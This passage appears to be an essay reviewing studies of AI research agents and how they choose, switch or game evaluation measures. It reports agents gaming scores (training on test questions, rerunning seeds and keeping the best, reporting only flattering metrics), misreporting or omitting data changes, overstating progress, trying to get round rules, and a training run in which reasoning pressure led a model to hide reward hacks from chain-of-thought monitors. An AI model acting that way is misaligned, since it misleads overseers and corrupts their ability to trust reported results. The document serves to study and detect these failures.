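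EURISKO varied its rules and favoured those with high worth, so a rule that raised its own worth would survive whether or not it helped to discover anything. This could happen without anyone intending it. Nobody could detect the problem from the worth numbers, because the rule had corrupted them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, some by satisfying an objective as written but not as intended. People pass such stories on because they are striking, so a collection of them can't show how often agents misuse a measure. Estimating that requires reading the records of many ordinary runs.

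### The first measure on the list

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two systems that write whole research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, would report whichever measure made their results look better. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have read about it. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Two measures suited the task equally well. One gave extra weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colours. The researchers then corrupted some of the test labels so that scores on one measure were lower. In one version, a simple baseline program scored 68% on the shape measure and 71% on the colour measure.

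Agent Laboratory's choice of measures followed the order of its instructions. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs. In ten of those runs the shape measure tended to come out lower, so a system selecting the more flattering result should have reported the colour measure. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs.

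The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs, and instead used something else, such as training loss or a score it devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. But the two measures differed by only a few points, so the systems had little to gain from choosing between them, and occasional cheating could easily not show up in ten runs of each kind.

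Both systems also changed their test data and did not always disclose it. In another experiment, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should limit accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had often tested its methods on part of the data or on data it had made up, and the final papers sometimes left this out.

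A more systematic fault was in how the systems choose which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments whose ranking was the same on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. This resembles outcome switching in clinical trials, but here the cause is a design in which the selection step has access to the test scores. Developers could fix this by hiding the scores from that step.

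Both systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may choose measures more sensibly.

### When the question had no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The people who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference, and rejected both.

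One task was to find a way to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has shifted. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Laudan's realizability test lets a researcher drop an aim that is out of reach, but only with grounds for thinking it is. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The agent had done little to test its ideas before dropping them. It used real datasets, but introduced only artificial shifts in them until a final set of experiments. Its instructions may have made matters worse, because they required a paper and gave it no way to report that it hadn't found an answer.

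Both agents could also send drafts to several AI reviewers, and both relied too much on the most favourable one. The system's built-in reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, but an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. When reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.

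Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean deceiving a judge into giving a high score to an unsupported result. The agents had started with claims that would have appealed more to readers and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was itself close to reward hacking. David Africa, who reviewed the second paper, thought its results came from "post hoc choices". But the detector paper's negative claim was explicit, so Nguyen could see how little evidence supported it.

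Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of the detector project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though developers have released stronger models since.

### Holding agents to a direction

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to stop agents from giving up early. In their environment, Station, six agents built on models from three developers choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung added two mechanisms for open-ended work.

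After a warm-up period, each agent has to send a research proposal to another agent, the Supervisor, and commit to it for a fixed time. The Supervisor lets an agent switch only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is missing. Every 50 turns, each agent also has to stop for what Du and Chung call Meta Reflection, which might include questions such as whether a human researcher in the field would find its work new or important. GPT-5.5 writes all the answers, whichever model the agent normally runs on, to encourage a more independent view. The commitment works like one of Laudan's temporary holds, and the reflection gives the agent a regular time to reconsider.

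Du and Chung tested Station by giving its agents the questions from three published papers, without the findings or internet access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
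| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

When Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, the rate on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They removed both at once, in three runs on one question, so we can't tell which one helped. Station still did far better than the other systems without them, so most of its advantage must come from something else in its design.

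Meta Reflection did redirect at least one agent usefully. The agent had been analysing how the game-playing AI kept track of walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to the boxes the AI has to push.

Station did worst on the question about time. The original paper explained how networks hold information and then forget it. Without anyone proposing a change of aim, Station's agents often worked instead on making the networks remember more, which gives a clear score to improve. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

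Counting rediscoveries is also biased, because agents get no credit for good findings that the original researchers didn't make. Du and Chung therefore asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 proposals that went beyond it. Three quarters got 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details. These ratings are one person's opinion, and someone who has published on a question may prefer their own approach.

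### Mistaking noise for progress

Because it is hard to tell whether an agent's conclusion is right in open-ended work, *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the conclusion follows from what the agent did. A language model reads the agent's log and picks out the agent's beliefs, predictions and experiments, each with an exact quotation. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the log. The method then links each statement to the experiments that bear on it. An agent gets no credit for writing that it tested something unless the log contains a test and its result.

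Most of the scores are simple fractions. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments, and for 30 of them it read the result and reached a verdict that it never withdrew. Of its 59 checks, 33 changed whether the evidence supported something it had written. The run's score for experiments is the average of those two fractions, 0.52.

Shi and colleagues applied this to 119 existing runs from three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks had logged the true result of each experiment, so the researchers could check how often the agents were right about their own progress. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed beat the best result so far. In chip design 29% did, about the same as the rate for experiments on which the agents gave no verdict (31%).

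In the training contest, rerunning the same setup changes the loss by more than most deliberate changes do, so an agent that treats every lower loss as an improvement will often be wrong. It could run each version nine times and compare the averages, which would cut the random error to a third but take nine times the computation. The mistakes also affect later work, and 194 of the contest's 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real.

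The third benchmark, PostTrainBench, gives an agent ten hours to train a small model for a particular test. Shi and colleagues found that reward hacking depended heavily on the task. They flagged it in 10 of 14 runs on a test of calling software functions and in none of 15 on a mathematics competition. When GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 gamed the test, they mostly wrote training examples based on its questions. The GPT models rarely gamed the test, and when they did, they usually reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best result.

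The benchmark's own auditors had found cheating in 11 runs, and the new method flagged 10 of them. It also flagged about a dozen runs that the auditors hadn't. Some of those may be false alarms, but others may be real cheating, because the auditors had looked for only two kinds.

On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This seems to conflict with Station's result, where agents seem to have benefited from staying with an idea. The difference may be that these tasks have scores, so an agent can tell fairly quickly when an idea has stopped improving the score. In chip design, fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of the experiments and produced 10% of the gain. On a question with no score, a quick failure is weaker evidence that the idea is bad.

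### When people choose the measure

Agents have done much better where people chose the measure and the agents couldn't alter it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed ways to train each fault out of a small model, and a separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks.

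The score was the geometric mean of a method's progress on each benchmark, where progress was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. A method that closed 10% of the gap on all three would score 0.1 and beat one that closed 90% on two and none on the third, which would score zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

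On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

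Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, with no results in it. The system attached this paper unchanged to the result, so the agent couldn't invent a different rationale afterwards. A monitoring model also compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match.

Even so, a later check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five reruns will be 2.3 points too high on average. In most of the others, the agent tried to get round the rules on what it could do, and none of those attempts reached the top three. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

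### Judging which research is worthwhile

In Anthropic's experiment, people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. Models have so far shown less skill at such decisions. In the two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. The built-in reviewer mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

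Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. But an agent that can't tell a serious fault from a minor one is poorly equipped to choose its own measure, because it may pick one that misses the serious fault.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with published human research in four fields. The models were better at identifying the directions a field was working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals with ideas found in no human paper, which suggests that these ideas weren't opportunities everyone had missed.

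### Penalties for admitting a shortcut

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text is one of the best places to learn why an agent changed a measure. But training can make this reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google had examined a small training run that rewarded or penalised the model partly for what it wrote in its reasoning.

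During the run, which put pressure on the model's reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

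If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less.

Those were shortcuts under a fixed standard, in one small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But a team that marks down every report admitting to a new measure, and then trains its agents on those marks, may likewise teach them to leave the admission out. It would be safer to judge the change by its reasons and never penalise the agent for reporting it.

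### Telling revision, gaming and error apart

A result can look better than it should for different reasons. The agent may have deliberately revised its standard, as the agent in the detector project did when it gave up on building a detector. It may have gamed the standard, raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. EURISKO's rule and the model that exploited HASE's incomplete evaluator both did this. Or it may have made an error, applying the right standard but getting the wrong answer, like the agents that mistook noise for a faster way to train.

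A team should assess the reasons for a revision, close the loophole behind a case of gaming, and correct an error. It needs different records to tell which of these it is dealing with.

| What happened | Records that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate revision | Dated versions of the standard, with the reasons the agent gave at the time |
| Gaming | Every run, including discarded reruns, with the code and training data, and a score on a test the agent hasn't seen |
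| Plain error | The raw results, and repeat runs with fresh random seeds |

The AI Scientist-v2's substituted measures don't fit neatly into any row of the table. The standard changed, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that the system had a reason for changing it. Dated versions of the standard would at least show that it had changed.

These records are useful even if they don't show what an agent intended. If a log contains 20 runs of one recipe and the paper reports only the best, the reported score is too high whether the agent was cheating or careless.

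Sometimes an agent's log contains a judgement that its final answer leaves out. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an agent data from simulated worlds with slightly unfamiliar laws of physics. In one, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but reported the textbook law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that was simpler. The textbook law predicted new data well enough to pass the test. In a paper presenting the agent's result, this would look like an ordinary discovery, but the log shows that the agent had found a more accurate law and given simplicity more weight than accuracy. The study is small and unfinished, so it can't show how often agents do this.

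Logs are less useful when agents write little down. In the PostTrainBench runs, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2 stated between 33% and 43% of their ideas before running the first experiment that tested them. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 stated 2% or 3%, though the difference may be partly because logs can leave out a model's reasoning. If an idea first appears in the log after the result, readers can't tell whether the agent had planned to judge the result that way.

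Someone also has to find the relevant part of a very long record. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the two systems' papers for four kinds of fault. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 76% of the projects that misused measures but also wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones.

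Half the projects in that test were faulty, many because the researchers had planted the fault. If only ten papers in a hundred had misused a measure, an auditor with the same error rates would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 90. The flags could help a person decide which logs to read first, but most would be false.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that a team could wrongly conclude that a new model was safe because the research contained a systematic mistake that neither the people nor the agents had spotted. They treat this danger as separate from sabotage.

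Of these problems, an undisclosed change of standard is probably the hardest for an outsider to catch. Repeat runs tend to expose a lucky score, and a hidden test often exposes an agent that has trained on the questions, but neither check exposes a change of standard. Suppose a team asks for the shape measure, and the agent finds that another score looks better and reports only that one. Every number in the paper may be accurate. Another laboratory can rerun the code, get the same result and count it as a successful replication, without learning that the method did badly on the measure the team asked for.
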